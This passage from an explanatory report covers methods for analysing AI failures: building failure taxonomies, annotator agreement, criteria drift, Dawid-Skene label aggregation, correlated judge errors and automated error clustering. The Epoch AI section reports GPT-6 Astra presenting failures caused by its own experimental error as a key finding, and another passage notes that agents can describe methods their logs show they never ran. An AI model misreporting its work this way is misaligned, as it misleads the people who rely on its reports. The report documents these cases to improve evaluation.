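Saturation also holds only for the source of the notes. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) drew up a first list of categories from 397 failures described in research papers, then tried it on 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. In the final count, 65 of the GitHub failures were badly formatted inputs. The papers had none, so reading them further would not have produced the category. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26% of the GitHub failures and 3% of those in the papers, while planning failures made up under 1% of the GitHub failures and 8% of those in the papers. Programmers probably report a broken connection more readily than a poor plan, which is harder to see, so neither set of percentages shows how often agents fail in each way.

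### Can evaluators borrow someone else's categories?

The best-known list of agent failures is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy for systems in which several agents work together. Researchers analyzed more than 150 traces (records of runs) by hand, using grounded theory, and identified 14 failure modes in three classes: faults in the system's specification and design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the work or stop at the right time.

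A ready-made list saves work and lets people compare systems, but it may not fit the failures being studied. When Li and colleagues matched their categories to MAST's, 63% of their GitHub failures fell into categories with no MAST counterpart. They also inspected 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them. All 14 MAST modes had at least one counterpart in their list. The comparison is a little unfair to MAST, which covers coordination between agents in finer detail and was not designed to describe a lone agent calling a broken service.

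*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), written in part by MAST's creators, argues that no fixed list can be enough. It used language models to draw up a separate list of failures for each of six domains. On average, two lists shared only 14% of their combined categories. A general list won't include a programming agent that uses a greedy strategy (taking the best-looking option at each step) on a problem that needs a more careful method, or a science agent whose arithmetic is correct but whose results break a physical law. Some of the difference may just reflect how finely each list divides similar faults. Still, the library would have little use for MAST's class about misaligned agents, since it has only one agent, and a MAST user would have no reason to think of large print.

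### What raises agreement between readers

In a pilot, Li and colleagues got a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they attributed mainly to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. They then rewrote the codebook, the boundary rules and the templates for extracting evidence from each report, froze the procedure, and labelled the whole collection. A second annotator, who had practised on other cases and saw none of the earlier labels, then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from the papers.

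| What the annotators had to decide | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agent responsible, or something outside it? | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| At what stage of the work did it fail? | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Which ability failed, such as reasoning or acting? | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| What type of failure was it? | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The rules that separate the stages are simple. For example, choosing a bad tool while planning is a planning failure, but choosing the right tool and then giving it malformed instructions is an execution failure. The templates and the practice may also have raised agreement, and because everything changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules.

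Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, reached a higher figure for a list of 45 failure patterns in agents that carry out scientific research. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs, revised the list, and repeated the process for a total of five rounds, reaching a kappa of 0.85 in the last. This figure probably overstates how reliable the codebook is, because by the fifth round the experts had learned a lot about how the others thought. Having a newcomer label runs using only the written rules would be a harder test.

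Cemri and colleagues accept a list of categories only when four language models agree on how to apply it, with a mean kappa of at least 0.75. Since agreement doesn't show that the categories are right, they also compared the results with expert labels on a separate collection of runs. Their method agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 when the same models used the collection's own handmade categories.

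### How many labels, how fine, and how deep?

Suppose the library's assistant recommends a nonexistent novel to someone who asked for non-fiction. A codebook that allows only one label will record either the invented book or the wrong genre, but not both. Fei and colleagues let each run have as many labels as it has failures. Li and colleagues first split 467 bug reports and code changes into 1,196 separate failures, then gave each failure one main label. Both methods record both faults, but a single disastrous run can then add several failures to the total, so it helps to count how many runs contain a fault as well as how many times it occurs.

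Coarse categories are easier to agree on than fine ones, but they may be too vague to act on. When Fei and colleagues compared an AI judge with human experts, kappa was 0.75 for the 45 patterns and 0.83 for the four broad causes behind them. There is also no single correct number of categories. AutoTraceGT normally merges a new category into an existing one if it can. When Lu and colleagues told it to treat merging and adding evenly on the software tasks, it ended with 26 categories instead of 20. When a different company's model did the coding, the typical number was 11.

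Li and colleagues separated similar failures if they differed in their cause, how someone could recognise them, or their remedy. By that rule, the library should split "made up", because checking titles against the catalogue would catch a nonexistent novel but not a nonexistent review of a real one.

The hardest choice is whether to label the symptom or the cause. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent whose call to an outside tool fails. The agent may have invented one of the values it sent, the request may have been valid but the service down, or the service may have returned bad data that the agent failed to check. All three look the same to a user but need different repairs. Recording the cause is therefore more useful, but the evidence for it is often missing. The second librarian, who guessed that the Sunday hours were out of date, had only the answer. Li and colleagues tell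 annotators to label the point where the defect entered if the record shows it, and otherwise the first point where it became visible. A general label covers cases whose cause nobody can determine.

Fei and colleagues use one set of labels for the stage at which a failure appears and another for its root cause. To assign them, the experts had to read the code, logs and data as well as the final report, because an agent can describe a method that its logs show it never ran.

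### Criteria drift

The librarians changed their categories as they read, and people also change their standards. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues noticed this when they watched nine people who build products with language models try out an evaluation tool (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). A model read tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things in each, and wrote a sentence about them. The participants marked its outputs good or bad and chose criteria, which the tool turned into automatic checks.

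Five of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them required extracted names to be proper nouns and at first marked an output bad if a single name wasn't. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs but work out what those criteria are as they grade, which the researchers call criteria drift.

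This is a strong argument against fixing the rubric first. A rubric written in advance omits faults that nobody has thought of, and its wording can leave open questions that its author hasn't considered. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. A third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The two participants who graded a few outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, but it didn't stop the drift.

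Drift isn't always an improvement. The proper-noun rule may have been too strict, or the two participants may have got used to the model's faults. One of them also twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier ones. If evaluators grow more lenient over a thousand answers, the error rate will appear to fall even if the model hasn't changed. The study was small, with one task and at most 40 minutes for each person, so it can't show how long drift goes on.

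It makes sense to freeze the codebook eventually, but late. Li and colleagues rechecked earlier records after every change to their categories, and froze the list only when they found no more recurring failures in a full pass that it couldn't describe. The librarians would need to do the same with their 150-word limit, which they may have chosen only after reading a few very long answers.

### Who should read first, a person or a model?

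In *Automating Error Analysis*, a write-up of a teaching session by Shankar, Husain (2026) calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. Husain recommends that a person read and annotate the records while software updates the list of categories, searches earlier records for each new one, and uses the labels so far to choose what the person should read next. This should find faults faster than reading at random. But as with the hate-speech game, the resulting collection isn't a random sample, so it can't show how common the faults are. To measure that, someone still has to apply the finished codebook to a random sample.

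In AutoTraceGT, language models also do the reading. One model reads each run and writes short codes, each with a quotation as evidence. Another groups the codes from a batch (software can also group notes by their embeddings alone), and a third decides whether each group belongs in an existing category. Lu and colleagues compared the results with categories experts had drawn up for three benchmarks.

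| Benchmark | Expert categories | AutoTraceGT categories | Expert categories covered | Experts' explanations of single runs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 20 | 75% | 82% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 11 | 17 | 74% | 58% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 10 | 13 | 91% | 88% |

These figures are approximate. No whole number of categories out of 11 comes to 74%, and the paper gives the number of runs per benchmark as about 500 in one place and as 50 or 100 in another. A language model decided which categories matched, and two people checked 100 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 87, and among those they overturned seven "no match" verdicts but only one "match", so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

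AutoTraceGT missed about a quarter of the expert categories on two benchmarks, and on GAIA it had no match for 42% of the experts' explanations. But the experts missed some behaviours too. On ALFWorld they had categories for invalid and impossible actions, but none for an agent that takes no action when it has to. On GAIA they had none for an agent that announces a change of plan and then carries on as before. On WebShop, their "inefficient plan" category included agents that alternated between turning pages and starting again without learning anything from either, but they had no separate category for this behaviour. The two people reviewed all 17 of AutoTraceGT's unmatched categories, judged every one to be a real behaviour, and agreed that 14 were failures.

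On this evidence, it makes sense to use both a person and the program. A complete AutoTraceGT codebook cost less than $2 in each of three trials, whereas Lu and colleagues estimate that a person would cost over $3 per run, assuming eight minutes at $25 an hour. They also advise treating the program's categories as hypotheses for people to review. There is good reason for the person to go first, although no experiment here tested that order. AutoTraceGT worked on runs already recorded as successes or failures, but the library's answers have no such record, and only the library can decide what counts as an error, such as whether four paragraphs about a fine are too many.

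### Expert readers at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has been grading models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to human employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

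That score doesn't help anyone fix the models, but the graders' descriptions do. The models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones such as coding and data analysis. On one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. On another, Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. A rubric for human staff might well not cover presenting one's own experimental error as a finding, and it takes a reader who knows the work to spot that.

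Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmarks.

An analyst doing axial coding might group the misread experiment and the crammed chart under "can't tell what matters". That would be a guess that the two faults share a cause, and they could just as easily have separate ones. With so few tasks, it is safer to keep the labels separate until there are more cases of each. The tasks also change. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

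## How are several people's judgements of the same output combined?

Even with a good codebook, evaluators sometimes give the same output different labels. The two librarians could talk through their three disagreements, but a project with thousands of outputs needs a rule. The most common rule is majority vote. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, three workers labelled each of 3,600 cases, and the label that at least two chose became final. A senior researcher stepped in only for the 152 cases (4.2%) where all three disagreed.

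The argument for majority vote goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose three evaluators each judge 70% of outputs correctly. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

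If three evaluators are each correct 70% of the time, their majority vote is correct 78.4% of the time. With five such evaluators the figure is 83.7%, with eleven it is 92.2%, and with enough of them it approaches 100%. But this calculation is valid only if one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

### Estimating each evaluator's errors

Majority vote also counts everyone equally, although some evaluators are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They studied patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and get different answers.

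In their model, every output has a true label that nobody can see. Each evaluator $r$ has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $\pi_r[c,o]$ is the probability that $r$ gives the label $o$ to an output whose true label is $c$. Since the true labels and the matrices are both unknown, the method starts from a guess at the labels, often the majority vote. It then alternates between estimating the matrices from the current labels by counting and using the matrices to work out the probable labels.

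Let $q_{ic}$ be the current probability that output $i$ has the true label $c$, and let $y_{ir}$ be the label that evaluator $r$ gave it. The counting step estimates how common each label is ($\mu_c$) and how each evaluator behaves. With $N$ outputs, all labelled by everyone,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ic}, \qquad \pi_r[c,o] = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ir}=o} q_{ic}}{\sum_i q_{ic}}.$$

The labelling step then uses those estimates to update the probabilities:

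$$q_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c,y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c',y_{ir}]}.$$

In an invented example, three librarians, Anna, Ben and Cara, each judge the same 400 answers from the library's assistant. Their verdicts on each answer can combine in eight ways.

| Anna | Ben | Cara | Answers | Majority | Chance it's wrong, after one round | Chance it's wrong, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
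| Right | Right | Right | 149 | Right | 0.4% | 2% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Right | 24% | 64% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 21 | Right | 10% | 23% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 21 | Right | 10% | 23% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Wrong | 76% | 80% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 45 | Wrong | 89% | 96% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 45 | Wrong | 89% | 96% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 65 | Wrong | 99.6% | 99.7% |

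By majority vote, 164 answers are wrong and 236 are right. Ben accepted 45 of the wrong answers, so the first estimate of his miss rate is 27%. He also rejected 21 of the right answers (9%). Cara's figures are the same. Anna accepted only 9 of the wrong answers (5%) but rejected 45 of the right ones (19%), so at this stage she looks harsh.

Anna alone rejected 45 of the answers. The probability that an answer is wrong, and that Anna rejects it while the other two accept it, is 0.41 × 0.945 × 0.274 × 0.274, or about 0.029. The probability that an answer is right and gets the same three verdicts is 0.59 × 0.191 × 0.911 × 0.911, or about 0.093. The chance that such an answer is wrong is therefore 0.029/(0.029 + 0.093), or 24%.

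In the next round, each of those 45 answers counts as 24% wrong. This makes Anna look less harsh and the other two more lenient, which raises the 24% further. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes dozens of rounds to settle. In the final estimates, Anna misses 10% of faults, Ben and Cara each miss 40%, and all three reject 10% of good answers. Answers that only Anna rejected now have a 64% chance of being wrong, and the estimated number of wrong answers has risen from 164 to 200. If the model's assumptions hold, the majority verdict is correct for 88% of answers, compared with 90% for Anna alone and 91% for the model.

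How common a label is also affects the result. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators choose a category that applies to only a fifth of items, and the third, the most accurate, chooses the other category. Under the model, the majority's choice has an 11% chance of being right. The paper also points out that an annotator who answers without looking has no effect on the result, because their matrix has the same numbers in every row.

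### What a matrix reveals about a person

Ben's confusion matrix is a description of the mistakes he keeps making.

| | Ben says right | Ben says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 90% | 10% |
| **Answer is wrong** | 40% | 60% |

The right-hand column shows the two rates from signal detection theory, $F$ and $H$. Ben's rates give a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of about 0.5, compared with 2.6 and 0 for Anna. So Ben is worse than Anna at telling wrong answers from right ones, and more reluctant to call an answer wrong.

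With more labels, the matrix shows which categories a person mixes up. If the librarian who filed a nonexistent novel under "wrong fact" does this regularly, the "made up" row of their matrix will have a large number under "wrong fact". *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes using such matrices to target training and revise guidelines. If most evaluators confuse the same two categories, the rule separating them probably needs rewriting, but if only one does, it is easier to talk to that person.

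The matrix doesn't show which outputs a person misjudges, though. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that an item's true label is the only thing about it that affects a person's verdict. Ben's matrix would be the same whether he missed 40% of every kind of fault or missed every fault about the café and very few others, so finding the pattern still requires sorting his mistakes by topic.

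### When everyone makes the same mistake

The model also assumes that evaluators err independently given the true label. Suppose instead that they all share a misconception that makes them misjudge the same 20% of outputs. On the other 80%, they err independently and each is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Evaluators | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, with the shared misconception |
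|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

With three evaluators, the shared misconception is hardly noticeable in the overall accuracy, but adding more evaluators will never raise accuracy above 80%. The verdicts on the outputs they all misjudge also look the most reliable, because nobody dissents. With eleven evaluators, slightly more than half of all unanimous verdicts would be wrong, because the evaluators err independently on the other outputs and so seldom all agree on them.

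*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters have in common in a given case, and $p(S)$ for the chance that one of them is right in that case. As the number of voters grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If a shared influence makes people less accurate but still right more than half the time, adding voters will make up for it. Voting can't fix cases where the typical evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right.

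Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this, because it infers accuracy from agreement. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara all believe that the library renews loans six times, when the limit is three. They will all accept the assistant's false answer, and the method will estimate only a 2% chance that the answer is wrong. If a fourth librarian who knows the rule rejects the answer, the method will lower its estimate of that librarian's accuracy.

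The best measurements of how often judges share errors come from machine judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models, all since superseded, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors, and 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than majority vote, at 70.7%.

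Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. On the same kind of task, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

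People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This estimate is rough because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a misconception most of them held would have counted as correct.

### Bringing in outside knowledge

No calculation on the votes can reveal a mistake that all the voters make. One way to catch such mistakes is to mix in items with known answers. The library could include questions whose answers are in its own rulebook. If a misconception affects 20% of outputs, 20 randomly chosen items will almost certainly include one that exposes it, but if it affects 2%, the chance is only 33%. Known answers can also anchor the Dawid and Skene estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values, because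 it had only two language models labelling comments in code, and when two labellers disagree, their votes alone can't show which is wrong.

Experts are another source, but their expertise may not help much if they read quickly. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers check chatbot answers to medical questions, including some answers with planted errors. At least two people checked each of 1,741 sections. They disagreed about 402 and agreed on the other 1,339, calling only six of those wrong. GPT-5, acting as a judge, then flagged 389 sections that no annotator had marked.

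A separate group of medical experts reviewed 834 doubtful sections and found errors in 692 of them. Measured against their verdicts, a single annotator in the first round had caught 21% of the errors, and the medical professionals in that round had caught fewer than the other annotators. It probably helped the later experts to look at one suspicious section at a time, with comments explaining what might be wrong. The comments may also have misled them, since in 8% of their judgements the experts saw no error until they had read the comments. When two experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time.

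The choice of answer key had a dramatic effect on how good the machine judge looked. Against the first annotators' unanimous verdicts, only 2% of its alarms were correct. Against the key that included the experts' verdicts, 90% were. A developer who trusted the unanimous verdicts would have thrown away a useful detector. (The 90% is a little flattering, because the judge had helped to choose what the experts saw.)

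Evaluators from different backgrounds can also help, provided they make different mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. For the renewal question, a colleague from the loans desk would help more than another three librarians from other branches. One well-informed person among eleven can be outvoted, but a ten-to-one split gives someone a reason to check.

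### Overruling the vote

A reviewer who examines the evidence again will often disagree with the majority. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Three annotators independently recorded which of four kinds of failure each run contained, which was the main one, and where it began, noting both the step and its type. A fourth annotator then read the whole run and the three records, and wrote the final label. This annotator could change anything.

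| The first three annotators | Runs | What the fourth did |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same label | 210 | Kept it in 187, changed it in 23 |
| Two agreed | 214 | Sided with the two in 124 and the one in 48, wrote a new label in 42 |
| All gave different labels | 112 | Chose one of the three in 77, wrote a new label in 35 |

All three earlier annotators fully supported the final label in 34.89% of runs, and none of them did in 18.66%. The second figure overstates the disagreement, because full support means matching every part of the label. An annotator who got the step and the main failure right but left out a secondary one does not count as fully supporting it.

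Still, when two annotators agreed against a third, the fourth disagreed with the pair's label 42% of the time. Under the *SafeTutors* procedure, nobody would have looked at those cases again. A two-to-one vote is weak evidence, though simpler labels would probably produce fewer reversals.

The fourth annotator may have been wrong in some of these runs, since nobody repeated that part of the work. Of the 123 failure labels that only this person added, 86 were for the same category, repeated or stalled progress. The first three annotators may have tended to overlook it, or the fourth may have defined it too broadly. Luan and colleagues released both the original and final labels, so other researchers can investigate this.

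### Should disagreement be settled or kept?

The case for settling disagreements is that many of them are about facts. For example, a library either opens on Sundays or it doesn't, and recording that 60% of evaluators think it does won't help anyone fix the assistant. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that statistics about disagreement can't show which verdict is correct. In that study, two people judged 120 agent runs without seeing any automatic verdicts, and they disagreed about some aspect of 62. They resolved these disagreements at a meeting by reviewing the evidence, and wrote down a reason for each decision.

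The case for keeping individual judgements is strongest where people have different standards. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, cites evidence that people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive. A majority label on such material therefore partly depends on whom the researchers hired. A single label also discards how the remaining judgements were divided. Li, Yu and Li give the example of an item for which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. If a judge is scored against the majority label, choosing the second label counts as just as wrong as choosing the third.

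*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates confusion matrices much as Dawid and Skene do, but scores AI systems using the resulting probabilities instead of turning them into verdicts. Each of the 45 answers that only Anna rejected would earn the assistant 0.36 of a point, instead of 1 or 0. On a set of chatbot answers where annotators were unanimous only 17% of the time, scoring this way made the ranking of systems less sensitive to which annotators took part. In simulations where the truth was known, however, ordinary Dawid and Skene verdicts were closer to the truth. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if evaluators share biases.

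It makes sense to settle the factual disagreements and keep the others, at least until the people responsible have set a standard. In either case, it is worth storing each person's original label, which takes almost no effort. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) recommends storing them after an experiment in which 18 people labelled videos, sometimes starting from an AI's suggestions. The suggestions made their labels more consistent, which could mean that people were more accurate or that they were copying the same mistakes, and nobody could investigate which without the individual labels.

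Some disagreements are slips. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), on finding arguments with unstated parts, proposes looking for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, since these are the most likely to be inconsistent. This is a reasonable way to choose which votes to recheck, but being unusual is a bad reason to delete a vote. Ben, for example, rejects fewer answers than he accepts, but his rejections are stronger evidence than his acceptances. By his confusion matrix, he is six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and only about twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

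## How do algorithms find patterns in thousands of judgements?

Once evaluators have decided which outputs are wrong, someone still has to find what those outputs have in common. A person can do this for 30 faulty answers but not for 30,000, so programs do much of the sorting. They use three main methods, and many systems combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery | Cases, with a record of which ones the model got wrong | Groups of similar cases with many errors, sometimes with a phrase for each |
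| Critique clustering | A written comment on each faulty output | A list of issues, with the number of outputs that have each one |
| Contrastive description | Failed cases and similar successful ones | A description of the error and of where it stops |

### Grouping the failed cases

Researchers developed slice discovery mainly for classifiers, models that sort images or texts into categories. (A slice is a group of cases with something in common.) An early version came from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*. Their program takes the numbers that a classifier computes for each case just before giving its answer. The program treats these numbers as an embedding and looks for the region where the classifier does worst. Let $x_i$ be the position of case $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be its loss, which is larger the more wrong the classifier is. The program chooses a centre $\mu$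 and a tightness $\tau$ to maximise

$$\frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0\right), \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

The weight $k_i$ is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 further out, so the fraction is the average loss inside the "spotlight". Without the minimum size $S$, the spotlight would shrink onto the single worst case. To find another region, the program discounts the losses it has already covered and searches again.

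The results depend heavily on the size of the spotlight. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights holding from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest had no visible theme and the largest took in too much, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else. Among 20,000 Amazon reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish. The model had learned the task from English sentences and consistently labelled the Spanish reviews negative. A list of the worst individual errors would not have shown this, because it consisted almost entirely of reviews where the answer key was wrong, with a star rating that contradicted the text.

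The Spotlight leaves people to work out what each group has in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added automatic descriptions. Their program works in three steps:

1. It turns each image into an embedding, using a model that places images and phrases in the same space. A photograph of the sky lies near the word "sky".
2. It groups images that lie close together and also tend to share a true label and a prediction.
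3. It averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and returns the closest phrase from a list of thousands.

Suppose a bird detector keeps reporting birds in photographs of empty sky. These photographs lie close together, and all have the label "no bird" and the prediction "bird". After the program subtracts the average birdless photograph, what remains should be close to "sky".

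To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with a known weakness, for example by making one kind of image rare in the training data. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, more than earlier programs did. On ordinary photographs, its first-choice phrase correctly named the group in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of weakness. Domino always returns the closest phrase, even if the match is poor, so a developer can't tell from the phrase alone whether it fits the group.

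Having people write the descriptions doesn't fully solve this. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of images from Domino and a similar program, and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers gathered up to 40 images matching each of the 180 descriptions and measured the detector's accuracy on them. People were right more often when they had seen these groups than when they had seen random errors, so the grouping helped. However, the number of images in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. As with the clear-framed glasses, the detector may have got many other matching images right. Different people also often described the same group differently.

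### Topic or kind of failure?

A program that groups questions by their embeddings mostly groups them by topic. This can separate errors that belong together, as in these four invented answers from the library's assistant.

| | Question | Faulty answer | Topic | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many times can I renew a book? | Six (it's three) | Loans | Wrong fact |
| 2 | I've used up my renewals. How can I keep this book? | Renew it online | Loans | Ignored request |
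| 3 | When is the children's story hour? | Tuesday (it's Thursday) | Events | Wrong fact |
| 4 | My son is too old for story hour. What else is on? | Story hour | Events | Ignored request |

Two numbers can describe each question, one for loans and one for events, and two more can describe each error, one for false statements and one for ignoring the user. Answer 1 might have (0.9, 0.1) for the question and (0.9, 0.1) for the error. Answer 2 might have (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and answer 3 might have (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2).

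| Distance from answer 1 | Question only | Error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer 2 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| To answer 3 | 1.13 | 0.14 | 1.14 |

Grouping by question puts answer 1 with answer 2, while grouping by error puts it with answer 3. When all four numbers are used, answer 1 is equally close to both, so its group depends on how much weight the question numbers and the error numbers each get.

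In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare each wrong answer with the right one and describe the error. The program joins this description to the question and makes an embedding of the combined text. They include the description because, they say, embeddings of the question alone mix up different errors within the same task. But including it doesn't guarantee that the error will affect the grouping more than the topic does. One group they report for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a subject in spectroscopy, which sounds more like a topic than a way of failing.

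*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later system for agents, makes embeddings from a summary of the failure, its cause, the condition that triggered it, the stage of the task and the action that would have corrected it, but does not include the question. It then subtracts the average of all the embeddings from each one, because any two descriptions of agent failures resemble each other to some extent.

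For a developer, the kind of failure is usually more useful. Fixing answers 1 and 3 requires better facts, while fixing 2 and 4 requires an assistant that takes in what the user has said. A library user, however, knows the topic of their question but not whether the answer is wrong. Kinds of failure are only categories of error, so finding a pattern still means working out which questions lead to them.

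### Grouping written critiques

Critiques describe the fault, so grouping them is less likely to produce a list of topics. People could write the critiques, but in the recent systems, such as AutoTraceGT, a language model does.

In the tool CLEAR (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025), a machine judge reads every answer and gives it a score and a short critique. The judge can work with or without an answer key. In one version, a language model then shortens the critiques, lists the issues that recur in a batch of them, merges duplicates, and matches each critique to one or more issues on the list.

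The results therefore depend on the judge and its instructions. The judge found fault with 48% of an older model's answers to technical support questions when it had a general prompt, and with 82% when it had a prompt specific to the task. The percentages in such a report count the judge's complaints, so they are only as reliable as the judge. The human check on CLEAR was a survey of 12 practitioners, who gave it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness. The survey is useful for the tool's designers, but it can't show whether the issues CLEAR reported were real.

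*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on a similar program. The program uses an automatic score, rather than the language model, to pick out faulty outputs. The model then compares each faulty output with a reference answer and identifies the most important issue. It goes through these issues one at a time, adding each to an existing type or creating a new type with a name and a definition. The result is a list of types with the number of issues in each.

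The researchers annotated 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets themselves. The best models' explanations matched theirs in about two thirds of cases, and the smallest model's in 31%. (All these models are now old, and current ones may do better.) Another language model judged whether explanations matched, and some of its rejections were harsh. For one answer, the annotator wrote that the output hit its length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that it was incomplete. Both are true, though only the annotator's explanation shows a developer what to change. In another case, GPT-4o was wrong. The scoring program was looking for a name in Russian and the answer gave it in English, but GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, which could not have stopped the program from finding the name.

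Here are the human and machine reports on one of the tasks, rewriting abusive sentences politely. The categories are paired by meaning.

| Fault | Human annotator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence still abusive | 7 | 12 |
| English instead of Russian | 6 | 6 |
| Refused the task | 6 | 2 |
| Changed the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Added a comment | 4 | 4 |
| Left out part of the sentence | 3 | 1 |

The lists look alike, but a developer who had only GPT-4o's list would think refusals were rare. Totals can also match when the groupings differ on individual outputs. Chirkova and colleagues measured this disagreement with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by checking whether they put the same pairs of cases together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. With GPT-4o, the program's groupings scored 0.14 against the annotators'. The score was 0.73 on artificial data,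 where a model had reworded a set of known issues.

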